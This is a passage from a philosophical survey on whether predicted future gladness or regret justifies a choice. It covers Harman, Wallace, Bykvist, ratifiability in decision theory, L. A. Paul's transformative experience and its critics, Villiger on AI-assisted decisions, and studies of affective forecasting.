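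Harman replies with a possible case that this proposal can't explain. Suppose an agent ought to do something that would be best in every way she should care about. If she does it, however, she will develop a reasonable aversion that makes her wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will be glad. She will prefer having refrained either way, yet it would be a mistake to refrain for that reason. Harman's reply works only if there are reasonable aversions of this kind, and she leaves open whether there are. She considers torture, but can't find a convincing case in which being tortured is best for someone who could still reasonably regret the choice that led to it.

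A more ordinary problem with Hare's proposal is that it excludes too much. Taken literally, it would not let a patient take aspirin on the grounds that it will cure her headache, since the cure depends on the aspirin. Limiting the proposal to preferences avoids this, but it still excludes some good reasons. Suppose a friend who knows your taste predicts that you will be glad you read a certain novel. Your gladness depends on reading it, since otherwise you will have no view about it. But if you would have disliked a bad novel, the prediction passes the likelihood test and is still a good reason to read this one.

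### Affirming what one cannot approve

R. Jay Wallace also separates being glad of a choice from having been justified in making it. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he defines affirmation as a preference, much like an intention, that something in the past should not have been otherwise, and all-in regret as the opposite preference. The young mother loves her child, who would not exist if she hadn't decided to conceive, so she is committed to affirming that decision and can't regret it all-in, even though it was unjustified. Thomas Nagel gives a simpler example in his review of Wallace's book for the London Review of Books. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your flight, which then crashes. Your friend should have kept his promise, even though you can't wish that he had.

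Wallace uses the distinction against Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, deserting his family for the South Seas. As Wallace reads him, Williams held that the painter's later success justifies the desertion because it leaves him unable to regret having left. Wallace denies that being unable to regret something justifies it. He thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent, since the family he wronged still have a complaint against him. The young mother is in an easier position because the person with a complaint about inadequate care is her child, who is glad to be alive and doesn't wish her mother had decided otherwise.

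In what Wallace calls the affirmation dynamic, loving someone leads us to affirm whatever was necessary for their existence. The dynamic is difficult to stop. If someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp because of a pointless war, loving that person seems to commit us to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this and calls it a modest form of nihilism. Nagel finds it extravagant and, in the *London Review of Books*, proposes a "statute of limitations" on how far affirmation reaches into the past. According to a review of Wallace's book *The View from Here* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he does little to defend the dynamic, considering how much depends on it.

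In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace grants that a person could coherently affirm those she loves and take no view about the conditions that produced them. In other contexts, people are glad that firefighters saved someone from a burning house without being glad that there was a fire. He claims only that we don't usually think this way about the people we love, and notes that nearly everyone who discusses the young mother assumes she can't regret conceiving.

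The fourteen-year-old girl can't use her future love for her child to defend conceiving now, whether or not love commits people to affirming the conditions that made it possible. If it does, people must affirm even terrible conditions, so affirming something is no sign that it was good. If it doesn't, she may love her child dearly and still not be glad that she conceived so young, so her prediction that she will be glad is doubtful.

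### Being glad on someone else's behalf

Parents also make this kind of forecast about their children, as when they insist on piano lessons because the child will be glad of them one day. Howard asks whether such a prediction can show that it is permissible for the parents to insist, which is a weaker claim than that they should. Gerald Dworkin thought it could, and described parental paternalism as a wager that children will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions.

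Howard tests the idea with a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown of the Fratellini family said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had foreseen his son's approval, he would have had no right to do it.

John Rawls described a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another, and thought it irrelevant that she might later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Howard agrees that the patient's approval justifies nothing if the psychiatrist can explain it only by pointing to the treatment. But she thinks Rawls goes too far, because every education helps to produce the values by which people later judge it. A grown pianist can defend her childhood lessons by explaining what is worthwhile about music, even though the lessons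 taught her to appreciate it.

For the same reason, Howard thinks that Harman's defeaters exclude too much. If parents must ignore any approval that comes from who their child has become, they can't appeal to it even for piano lessons or camping trips. Howard proposes predicting the child's attitude under every option instead of only one, and asking whether each attitude would be reliable. The clown's father meant to narrow his son's options, so he couldn't know whether the son's later approval would be genuine or only a way of making the best of things. The son would also be glad if his father left his legs alone, and the father would have no such reason to doubt that approval, so the comparison favours leaving them alone.

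Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that deafness would significantly narrow his options, and so has little reason to distrust his future gladness. Howard tries to avoid judging which life is better, but to distinguish Stevie from the clown she has to judge which life leaves more possibilities open. Her argument therefore still relies on a form of the disputed premise, since Harman would judge that differently. Even if Howard is right, Stevie would probably be just as glad of the implant if he had it, so his mother would have to decide on grounds other than his future attitudes.

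## What if you would endorse, or regret, whichever option you took?

"I'll be glad I did it" reasoning usually looks at one option. Howard's comparison of Stevie's attitudes with and without the implant shows why this is risky, since he would probably be glad either way. When there are two options, a forecast that covers both can come out in four ways. The table shows them for someone deciding whether to stay as she is or make a change. Each pair of numbers gives a later self's ratings of staying and of changing, in that order. (The numbers are illustrative.)

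| Pattern | Her ratings if she stays | Her ratings if she changes | Her later attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 6, 4 | 3, 9 | Glad either way |
| Self-defeating | 4, 6 | 9, 3 | Regret either way |
| Both selves favour staying | 6, 4 | 9, 3 | Glad if she stays, regret if she changes |
| Both selves favour changing | 4, 6 | 3, 9 | Glad if she changes, regret if she stays |

A choice is self-confirming if each option would lead the person to prefer that option afterwards, and self-defeating if each would lead her to prefer the other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives an example of each. A philosopher can either teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he leads. An unmarried woman knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideals, find that her marriage falls short of them and wish she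 were single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and wish she were married.

If a person would later favour a change whether or not she made it, she can't dismiss that preference as an attachment to whatever she happened to choose. But it might still come from an influence present in both outcomes. If everyone in her town admires people who leave, she may envy them if she stays and congratulate herself if she goes, regardless of what life elsewhere is like.

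In a self-confirming choice, she would be glad of whichever option she took, so she can't work out which is better just from the fact that she will be glad. She may be able to infer that neither is a disaster, provided she would recognise a disaster if she were living in one. In a self-defeating choice, she would regret either option, so the prospect of regretting one is no reason to take the other.

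### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

The fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving can reason that she should conceive now because she will be glad she did. But suppose that otherwise she would wait and have a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She would then be glad she had waited, because Tommy would never have existed if she hadn't, so by the same reasoning she should wait. The two conclusions contradict each other, even though both predictions are true. Harman notes that this proves something is wrong with the reasoning but doesn't show what. Her own explanation is that the girl's love for a child will give her a reason later that she doesn't have now.

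Approving of whichever option you took doesn't by itself make both choices reasonable. People do say "you can't go wrong" about choices like this, and "it's reasonable to conceive now" is at least compatible with "it's reasonable to wait". But Harman replies that it would still be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, because her life will go so much better if she waits, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that. She would be glad whether or not waiting was better, so by the likelihood test her gladness doesn't weaken the reasons she already had. The philosopher may be in a different position. If Oxford and Sweden are about equally good for him, either choice is reasonable because the options are evenly matched, not because he would approve of both.

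He also can't decide by deferring to the preferences he will actually have. As Bykvist points out, whichever life he chose, the philosopher's or the fiddler's, would then be best for him. He would have to know what he was going to choose before he could work out which choice was best, and by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about.

### Choosing the option you would be more glad of

In the self-confirming row of the table, the self who stays prefers staying by 2 points, while the self who changes prefers changing by 6. Perhaps the chooser should take the option she would be more strongly glad of. Harman tests this idea with a mother of four who has a happy family and a fulfilling career but is only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. She also knows that if she did, she would love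 the child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of the child not existing, even though she would recognise that stopping at four would have been wiser. If she does stop at four, she will be glad of that too, but only mildly. Harman's explanation is that "prudence does not stir the same passion or intensity that love does."

So the mother would be gladder about the unwise choice, partly because how glad people are about a choice depends on the gap they see between their life and the alternative. Suppose that with four children she would rate her life 8 and life with a fifth 6, a gap of 2. With five children, she might rate her harder life 5 and a life without the youngest −10, a gap of 15. Her love would widen the gap by making the alternative look terrible, although her life would be going less well than before. Her four older children would be worse off too, which counts against having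 a fifth however she feels about it.

### Glad if you do, sorry if you don't

Harman considers a more cautious principle that none of her main cases refutes. If a person knows that she will be glad if she does something and will regret it if she doesn't, then she should do it. Both attitudes must be reasonable, and neither can come from her being in a worse position to know the facts. By regret, Harman means an all-things-considered wish to have acted otherwise. (People also use the word for recognising that a choice had a bad side. The mother of five could regret the strain on her family in that sense without wishing she had stopped at four.)

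The principle applies when you would later favour the same option whichever one you took, as in Harman's own decision to work on a paper instead of going to a film, so it can't guide self-confirming choices. Harman doubts the principle because of a possible case, which she also used against Caspar Hare, where an agent who followed it would wrongly refrain from doing what was best. But the case requires reasonable aversions, the opposite of a parent's attachment to a child, and Harman isn't sure any exist.

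One of Bykvist's examples raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on unusual aversions. His numbers would fit a woman choosing between staying in her village and moving to a city. If she stays, she will be indifferent to village life, rating it 0, and slightly dislike the idea of city life, rating it −2. If she moves, she will be more enthusiastic about both, rating city life 6 and village life 8. She will prefer the village whatever she does, so by Harman's principle she should stay. But she would be indifferent to her life if she stayed, whereas she would like her life in the city, despite some nostalgia for the village. Bykvist concludes that city life would be better for her.

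If nobody else is affected, it is hard to see what reason she has to choose the life she would be unenthusiastic about, even though the principle is about what she should do and Bykvist is discussing what is good for her. Agreement between later selves is still useful evidence in ordinary cases like Harman's evening of work, where both selves respond to how much the work mattered. It is weaker evidence when a choice changes how warmly the person feels about everything.

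### When the decision itself brings news

In a self-defeating choice, no option will leave the person glad she took it. Decision theorists have studied choices of this kind in which her tastes never change and she regrets her decision only because of what it reveals. Their main tool is a test that Richard Jeffrey added to his evidential theory of choice. Problems like Newcomb's had convinced him that his theory sometimes recommended the wrong act (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). Jeffrey's advice was to choose what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). He called an act that passes this test "ratifiable".

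In the version of Newcomb's problem described earlier, suppose Mary has decided to take only box A. She should now be confident that it contains $10, but taking box B as well would still get her $1 more, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, she should expect box A to be empty, and leaving box B behind would still cost her $1, so this decision is ratifiable.

Some problems have no ratifiable option. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyses one that Andy Egan devised. You are pointing a gun at King Alfred. Killing him would start a golden age, which is worth 10 to you. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured, which is worth −10. If you don't shoot, nothing changes, which is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble and their shots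 miss. The lesion also makes people bolder. Seventy per cent of people with it would shoot, compared with 10 per cent of people without it.

Before you decide, your chance of having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But people who shoot and have the lesion make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of the population, while people who shoot and don't have it make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If you decide to shoot, your chance of having the lesion therefore rises to 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. If you decide not to shoot, the chance falls to 0.125 and shooting would have been worth 7.5, so you will regret either decision as soon as you make it.

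Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Joyce separates a strong and a weak form of this idea. In the strong form, it is never rational to choose something you know you will regret, so if you would regret whichever option you took, both are irrational. In the weak form, such a choice is irrational only if you have an alternative that you wouldn't regret. The weak form therefore rules out neither option, but it doesn't help you choose between them.

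Joyce rejects the idea that regret should decide the matter. He thinks you shouldn't act on your first calculation, because it leaves out some evidence you already have. Being inclined to shoot is a sign that you have the lesion. Taking this into account makes shooting look worse, so you become less inclined to shoot, which makes shooting look better. Joyce thinks you should keep adjusting until further reflection makes no difference, which happens when your chance of having the lesion is 0.5 and shooting and refraining are both worth 0. He holds that you can then rationally do either, even though you will regret it. On the method of updating he leans towards, deciding to shoot would raise the chance that you have the lesion to 0.875, and deciding not to shoot would lower it to 0.25.

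In his 2012 paper, Joyce says that rationality requires only that people choose the act that is best according to beliefs that reflect all the available evidence about what their acts will cause. Regret that depends on the further evidence they get from making the decision doesn't show that they failed to do this. Rabinowicz once thought that people had at least some reason to make choices that are stable in Jeffrey's sense and to avoid unstable ones, but he later concluded that stability gives them no reason either way.

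### When the change is in your tastes

The person aiming at King Alfred wants the same things throughout, and regrets the decision because of what it reveals about the lesion. The unmarried woman's standards, however, will change, so she could know every fact about her future marriage and still come to regret it. Joyce's method can't help her, because she can work out how likely she is to marry without learning whether marriage would be good for her. Jeffrey's test may also miss the problem, since just after deciding to marry she will still have her present standards and may be delighted with her decision. She will regret it later, when married life has changed her standards.

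The two causes of regret can occur together. If she discovers after the wedding that her husband has hidden large debts, she may regret marrying him by the standards she has always had. As with the runner, she could separate the causes by imagining a letter from her later self. If the facts in it would put her off marrying, she should try to find them out before deciding. If not, her regret will come from the change in her standards, and more information about her husband won't prevent it.

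Some choices stop being self-defeating once the person knows how she will feel. Bykvist notes that many people want to be married only if they would still want it once they were. If a woman with this conditional desire learns that she would come to prefer being single, she loses interest in marrying, and she will then prefer being single whether or not she marries. But if she wants to marry because she believes marriage is sacred, her desire doesn't depend on what she will want later, and the forecast gives her no reason to abandon it.

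Bykvist considers a longer-range version of Jeffrey's test for choices that remain self-defeating. On this version, an option is right if the person, after taking it, would rank it at least as high as any other. Neither marrying nor staying single passes this test, yet he thinks one of them can still be the right choice. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) proposes that a prudent choice should depend only on how the person would feel about each life while leading it, and not on how she would have felt about a life she never led.

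In the self-defeating row of the table, the self who stays rates her life 4 and the self who changes rates hers 3. On Bykvist's view she should stay, even though she will always think changing would have been better. This assumes that one self's 4 means more than another's 3, which is disputable. The comparison is easier if she would like one life and dislike the other. Suppose that if she stays single, she will dislike her life (−2) and be indifferent to the idea of marriage (0). If she marries, she will like her life (6) but like the idea of being single even more (8). On Bykvist's view, marriage is better for her, although she will regret it.

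Regret can be painful, but Bykvist argues that we shouldn't count it separately against marrying. The 6 is her attitude to her married life as a whole, including any regret, so subtracting more for regret would count it twice. He also shows that a separate penalty has strange results. Suppose a woman rates her own life 20 and a blissful life that she could never have led 100. If we subtract the difference, her score is 20 − 80 = −60. Her life would then be bad for her, although she loves it, merely because she can imagine a better one.

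Bykvist's rule would also seem to favour a drug that made people love whatever life they had. He avoids this by assuming that the attitudes he compares are rational, informed and autonomous, and he allows that the rule may apply only to lives that are equally worthwhile in other respects. These assumptions exclude the drug but leave it unclear how to treat a slow, ordinary change of values like the married woman's. The rule also requires her to predict how she will feel about being married while she is married, which she may be unable to imagine beforehand.

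## What if you cannot imagine the experience beforehand?

L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, nobody can make the kind of prediction that Bykvist's rule requires. In the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks you to imagine that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends, who used to share your interests and views, have all done it. They love their new lives, say they would never go back and urge you to join them. But they can't tell you what it is like, because only a vampire can know that.

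Most people would like to make such a choice by imagining each life and picking the one they would rather live. Paul argues that you can't imagine the vampire's life, so you can't compare it with your own. She also thinks relying solely on your friends' advice would be suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences.

The case raises an epistemic problem, because you don't know what the experience is like, and a personal one, because the experience will change what you value. The epistemic problem arises even for trivial choices, such as whether to have pineapple or durian for breakfast when you have never tasted durian, which some people love and others find repulsive. The personal problem would remain even if you could imagine the new life perfectly. A vegetarian who somehow learned exactly how delicious blood tastes to a vampire would still have to decide whether that future enjoyment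 was a reason to become one. Paul is mainly interested in choices that raise both problems, such as whether to have a first child or, for someone born deaf, whether to get a cochlear implant.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already raised the personal problem in *Big Decisions* (2006). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she argued that big decisions can't be assessed rationally because they tend to transform the people who make them. Paul added the epistemic argument. Standard decision theory ranks options by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Paul argues that if you can't know what being a parent is like, you can't know how valuable living through it would be for you, so you have no number to put into the calculation.

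### Knowing that an experience is good without knowing what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that you can estimate an experience's value without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience. Entry is free. You have no idea what happens in the closet, but you have excellent evidence that you would be glad you went in, so it would be rational to go.

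People can also learn the value of an experience by watching others have it, or by comparing it with experiences of their own. You can see that a dog chasing gulls on a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about whether he would like being a father.

Paul accepts that it can be rational to enter the closet, as Dougherty and colleagues report, but replies that people vary widely in how much they value many transformative experiences. Variation alone doesn't prevent you from calculating an expected value. Suppose half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. If you would value liking it at 4 and disliking it at −2, durian is worth 1 to you on average, so pineapple is the better choice if you value it at 2. The calculation is much harder when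 your evidence is vague, such as a guidebook saying that "many" people love durian, a friend calling it the king of fruits and someone else shrugging.

Dougherty and colleagues admit this but deny that it has anything to do with unimaginable experiences. They borrow Elga's example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very unclear how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though you know what toothpaste is like.

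Paul has another objection to relying on other people's reports. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that having a child would make her miserable but decides to have one because surveys of parents indicate that it would maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, since Anne seems to be ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Anne has simply changed her mind about what would satisfy them. That is plausible if parents report getting things that Anne already wants, such as companionship, but less plausible if they are happy because parenthood gave them new wants. In that case, their happiness doesn't show that having a child would satisfy Anne's present preferences.

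### Asking people who love what they chose

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) doubts that parenthood is unimaginable beforehand. She has a sister seven years younger, had loved a close friend's baby and had watched her own parents. When she had a child, it felt much as she had expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may have had the relevant transformative experience earlier, in which case becoming a parent was not transformative for her. This protects Paul's argument, but people then can't tell from the kind of choice they face whether the argument applies to them. For example, someone who has helped to bring up a nephew may not know whether that was close enough to parenthood.

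Harman also argues that testimony would be enough even if parenthood were unimaginable. In her version of the closet, many people have opened a mysterious box and are glad they did. They don't seem deluded, and they appear to be living more fulfilling lives. Someone who can't imagine a parent's devotion or exhaustion can similarly ask both parents and older people without children what they have gained and lost.

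Harman's earlier work raises a difficulty for this, since a parent's love can make it reasonable to be glad of the worse choice. A father who can't wish that he'd never had his son may wrongly conclude that having him made his life better. Harman replies that listeners should ask for his reasons. If he mentions only that he otherwise wouldn't have his son, they should discount what he says about the value of his life. If he has weighed the benefits of fatherhood against its drawbacks and what he might have done instead, his love is no reason to distrust him.

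This helps only if he can separate his judgment of his life from his attachment to his son, and he has lived only one of the lives he is comparing. It helps even less with the vampires. Paul adds a neighbour who was a vegetarian and practised Buddhism until a vampire bit her against her will. She now loves being a vampire. If a bite makes nearly everyone approve of having been bitten, whatever it does to their lives, the vampires' unanimous enthusiasm fails the likelihood test. The box is more convincing because the people who opened it seem to be doing well by standards you already accept.

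The box and closet examples therefore solve the epistemic problem but not the personal one. Dougherty and colleagues agree that standard decision theory, which evaluates options by a person's current preferences, doesn't specify how much weight she should give her future preferences. They regard this as a familiar problem unrelated to whether she can imagine the experience.

### Which people are you like?

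Statistics about other people are useful only if you resemble them in relevant ways. Sarah Moss (2018) uses this point to defend the claim that people can't know beforehand what a transformative experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with an example in which half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't *know* that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience, because she can't rule out being in the group with the 10 per cent chance.

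She can still make an estimate. If a fifth of the women decline, and 10 per cent of them find the birth miraculous, then 60 per cent of the others must find it so to bring the overall figure to 50 per cent. If she thinks she is as likely to decline as not, and knows nothing else that sets her apart, her chance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 35 per cent. Decision theory requires only a reasonable estimate, so she can choose rationally without the knowledge that Moss says she lacks. A reasonable estimate is harder to make if she has no idea which differences between people matter. For example, parents' reports may depend on some trait that nobody has thought to record.

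She may also not have thought of some of the possible outcomes. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, cites Steele and Stefánsson's work on it. Someone choosing a shellfish restaurant may wonder whether the food will be delicious or disgusting and never consider an allergic reaction, which has a probability of roughly 3 per cent. He can't give that outcome a value or a probability until he thinks of it. He may suspect that his list of outcomes is incomplete without knowing what is missing.

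Testimony partly makes up for this. The closet's customers have lived through whatever happens inside, so they can take account of things you would never have thought to consider. But they can't take account of anything that hasn't happened to them yet. If your friends became vampires last year, they can't tell you what being a vampire is like after three centuries.

### Choosing to find out who you will become

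In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul proposes making transformative choices according to "whether we want to discover who we'll become", and doesn't conclude that people should avoid them. You would decide whether you would rather learn what a vampire's life is like, with whatever new preferences it brings, or keep the life you have. You can answer that without knowing whether you would enjoy being a vampire.

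Choosing for the sake of discovery is sensible with a new fruit, since the worst that can happen is that you dislike the taste. When more is at stake, it is hard to see how the value of discovery could settle the matter by itself. The fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving might be intensely curious about who she would become as a mother, but she should still wait. And if she has to weigh her curiosity against what might go wrong, she needs the estimates of value that Paul's proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

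Chang (2015) argues in *Transformative Choices* that Paul is wrong to concentrate on experience. She discusses Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Even if he couldn't know what seeing would be like, he could know that it might bring him closer to his family and make him less dependent on others. Chang thinks such goods matter far more to this kind of choice than how the experience feels, and that they let him give the experience a rough value. A hedonist would reply that closeness and independence benefit May only through the experiences they produce. Chang's estimates are also very rough. She points out that having a child must be better than being skinned alive, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to have a child.

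According to Chang, the real challenge to standard theories comes from choices that transform people in the act of choosing. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. The decision itself may change who she is before she experiences anything there. Standard theories assume that the reasons for an option exist independently of the choice, because otherwise a man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff just by choosing to jump. Chang thinks people can still create reasons, within limits, by committing themselves to an option.

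Villiger explains that, in Chang's theory, commitment can create reasons only when two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as equally good. Medicine and philosophy might be on a par for someone choosing a career. By committing to medicine, she can make caring for others a reason for her in a way that it wasn't before. If Chang is right, a forecast that she will be glad can't tell her which career to choose, because her commitment will create the reason she later gives for being glad. The theory would not help the fourteen-year-old girl, whose options are not on a par.

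### What people say they weigh

Paul's argument threatens a decision only if the decision depends heavily on what the experience would be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tested whether decisions usually do. They imagine a woman who gives a weight of 0.4 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what being a parent would be like. Her partner is keen, and their finances favour neither option, so the weight for money is split equally. Before counting what parenthood would be like, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. Even if parenthood would feel so bad that all 0.25 counted against it, not having a child would reach only 0.425. She can rationally have a child without knowing what it would be like. But if what parenthood would be like had a weight of at least 0.5, it could always reverse the result.

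They then recruited people online and asked them to rate six considerations from 0 to 10. Thirty-nine people considered becoming a vampire, and 41 considered whether to leave Earth after an alien takeover. Another 81 considered becoming a parent, though the main analysis left out 28 who already had children. The remaining 53 gave these average ratings, shown beside those from a later replication:

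| Consideration in deciding whether to have a child | Reuter and Messerli (53 people) | Replication (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Consistency with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| Imagining what it will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Openness to becoming a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

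Reuter and Messerli converted each person's ratings into shares of the total, and imagining what parenthood would feel like had an average weight of 17 per cent. In the vampire case, imagining the experience came second, with 6.79, behind openness to change, with 7.18. Openness to change is close to what Paul recommends. In the alien case, imagining the experience came first, with 7.15, though not by a significant margin.

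The 17 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because six considerations with equal ratings would each have received about 17 per cent. Someone who rated the experience 10 would have given it half the total weight only if their ratings of the other five considerations averaged 2 or less.

Reuter and Messerli also estimate that people have about a 65 per cent chance of making a rational choice about parenthood. They went through all 32 ways in which the five considerations other than the unknown experience could favour or oppose having a child, and counted how often the experience could not have changed the result. They didn't ask participants which way each consideration pointed, for example whether their partner wanted a child, so the figure depends on treating all 32 combinations as equally likely. It doesn't measure how many people actually choose rationally.

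Paul and two psychologists responded with the replication, *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021). They suggest that the ratings reflect evaluability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is easy to assess. A shopper who can't judge the clarity of a diamond will choose by size, even if he would care about clarity once he knew how to judge it. People might likewise set aside what parenthood is like because they know they can't assess it.

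They recruited 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40, who ranked the six considerations in the same order. The participants then imagined being able to spend 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child and return with vivid memories. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay to do so. The median offer was $150, but the mean was $137,450 because a few people offered very large sums. Among people who wanted children but weren't certain, 96 per cent said they would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they didn't want any.

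This is good evidence that people want to know what parenthood is like, especially when they are undecided. It is weaker evidence that they would give the answer much weight. Some may just have liked the idea of visiting the future, though this doesn't easily explain why uncertain people were keener. Chituc and colleagues planned to test this by offering the same trip to parents considering a second child, who already know what parenthood is like. A visit also might not be a neutral source of information, because someone who came home remembering her love for a particular child might already have begun to change.

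### Could an AI system make the choice for you?

An AI system could collect far more testimony than any prospective parent. Villiger denies that such a system could make a transformative choice rational, even if it is unbiased and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist.

His first difficulty is that the data may not exist. Utility scales have no common zero or unit, so if another parent values parenthood at 40, you can't interpret that number unless you can match at least two points on her scale to points on yours. Verbal ratings, such as "liked" or "extremely liked", are easier to collect but imprecise. Inferring preferences from behaviour, as film recommendation systems do, wouldn't reveal whether parenthood was the better option for the people who chose it, because they didn't know that when they chose.

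A system could also use your own messages, posts and viewing habits. Villiger replies that it would have to combine these with a generalisation, for example that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. That generalisation relies on other people's values. A system that generalised only from your own past would have none of your values about parenthood to draw on. Villiger concludes that neither method reveals how you yourself would value being a parent. He doubts that talking to a simulation of yourself as a parent would be any better than talking to a real parent who used to be like you.

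Villiger cites Dougherty and colleagues but doesn't discuss the Mystery Closet, which is a counterexample to this part of his argument. The customers' reports also rely on other people's values, yet it is plainly rational to go in. A prediction can be about your values without being derived from them. Villiger accepts this for films, saying that a good recommendation system can give you some evidence about whether you will like one you haven't seen. You also don't need to match utility scales to decide about the closet, since it is free and you only have to know that going in is better than walking past.

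Deciding whether to have a child is harder because parents give up a lot and their reports differ, so it matters how good the experience would be for you. A system that found parents who were like you before they had children could still improve your estimate, though it might miss the trait that matters.

Villiger's remaining argument is that no prediction can determine how much weight to give to your present and future preferences, because that is a normative question. The closet case doesn't address this argument, since nothing suggests that the closet's customers come out with different values. But some transformative choices don't depend on how the preferences are weighted. Suppose a system could reliably predict that a man would find fatherhood worthwhile by the standards he has now, and also by those he would have later, whether or not he became a father. His present and future preferences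 would then agree, so their weights wouldn't matter. A human who hates the idea of drinking blood but would love it as a vampire does face a conflict, and would still face it if the system predicted both attitudes perfectly.

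## How well do people predict what they will come to prefer?

Villiger's system would predict what a person will prefer after a change. Most people have to predict this for themselves, but psychologists have mainly tested how well people predict their future feelings, which can differ from their preferences. For example, a woman might be miserable throughout her divorce but still prefer having left. Even if she predicted both correctly, that wouldn't show whether leaving was good for her.

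### Predicting how an event will feel

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared how happy people expected to be after an event with how happy people were afterwards. Students predicted their happiness two months after a break-up or six months into a new relationship. Assistant professors predicted theirs for the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these predictions with reports from other people who had been through the same events. They also questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and telephoned the same voters a month later. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

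| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Failing to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Getting tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Preferred candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Preferred candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People expected the bad events to make them much unhappier than people who went through them were. They predicted the effects of the good events more accurately, although the professors overestimated how happy tenure would make them. The professors' predictions were close for the sixth to tenth years after failing to get tenure. They predicted a happiness rating of 4.97, and people who had lived through those years averaged 5.23.

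Some of these comparisons are weak. The students who had recently broken up may have been people who minded break-ups less, and only seven professors had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The election study avoids comparing different people, but the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters. The paper's text and table also give opposite counts of winners and losers.

Gilbert and colleagues think several mistakes contribute. People may picture the wrong event, or focus on it so much that they forget what else will be happening in their lives. The researchers tested another explanation, that people are good at explaining away bad news but don't notice themselves doing it, so they don't allow for it. In one experiment, students considered an unflattering verdict on their personality from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The computer's verdict should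 be easier to dismiss. Across the laboratory studies, however, people expected to feel bad for just as long whether or not the news was easy to explain away.

The election study also found something closer to a change of preference. Before the vote, supporters of Ann Richards rated her opponent, George Bush, at 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and expected to give him the same rating a month after the election if he won. They actually gave him 3.60. He hadn't yet taken office, so they weren't responding to how he governed. They had come to think better of him once they couldn't change the result. This doesn't show that they were glad he won, since their opinion of him improved only slightly.

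If someone who relies on "I'll be glad I did it" underestimates how content she would be after a bad choice, she will overestimate how strong her contentment would be as evidence that the choice was good.

### Does the error come from the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of the error comes from how researchers word their questions. If a researcher asks a student how happy she will be in general two months after a break-up, she may think the question is how she will feel *about* the break-up. Two months later, the researcher asks only how happy she is in general, and she answers about her whole life. She may have correctly predicted how she would feel about the break-up, but the researcher never measured that. Levine and colleagues combined earlier studies and ran new experiments, and found that people predict the intensity of their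 feelings about an event better than they predict how they will feel in general.

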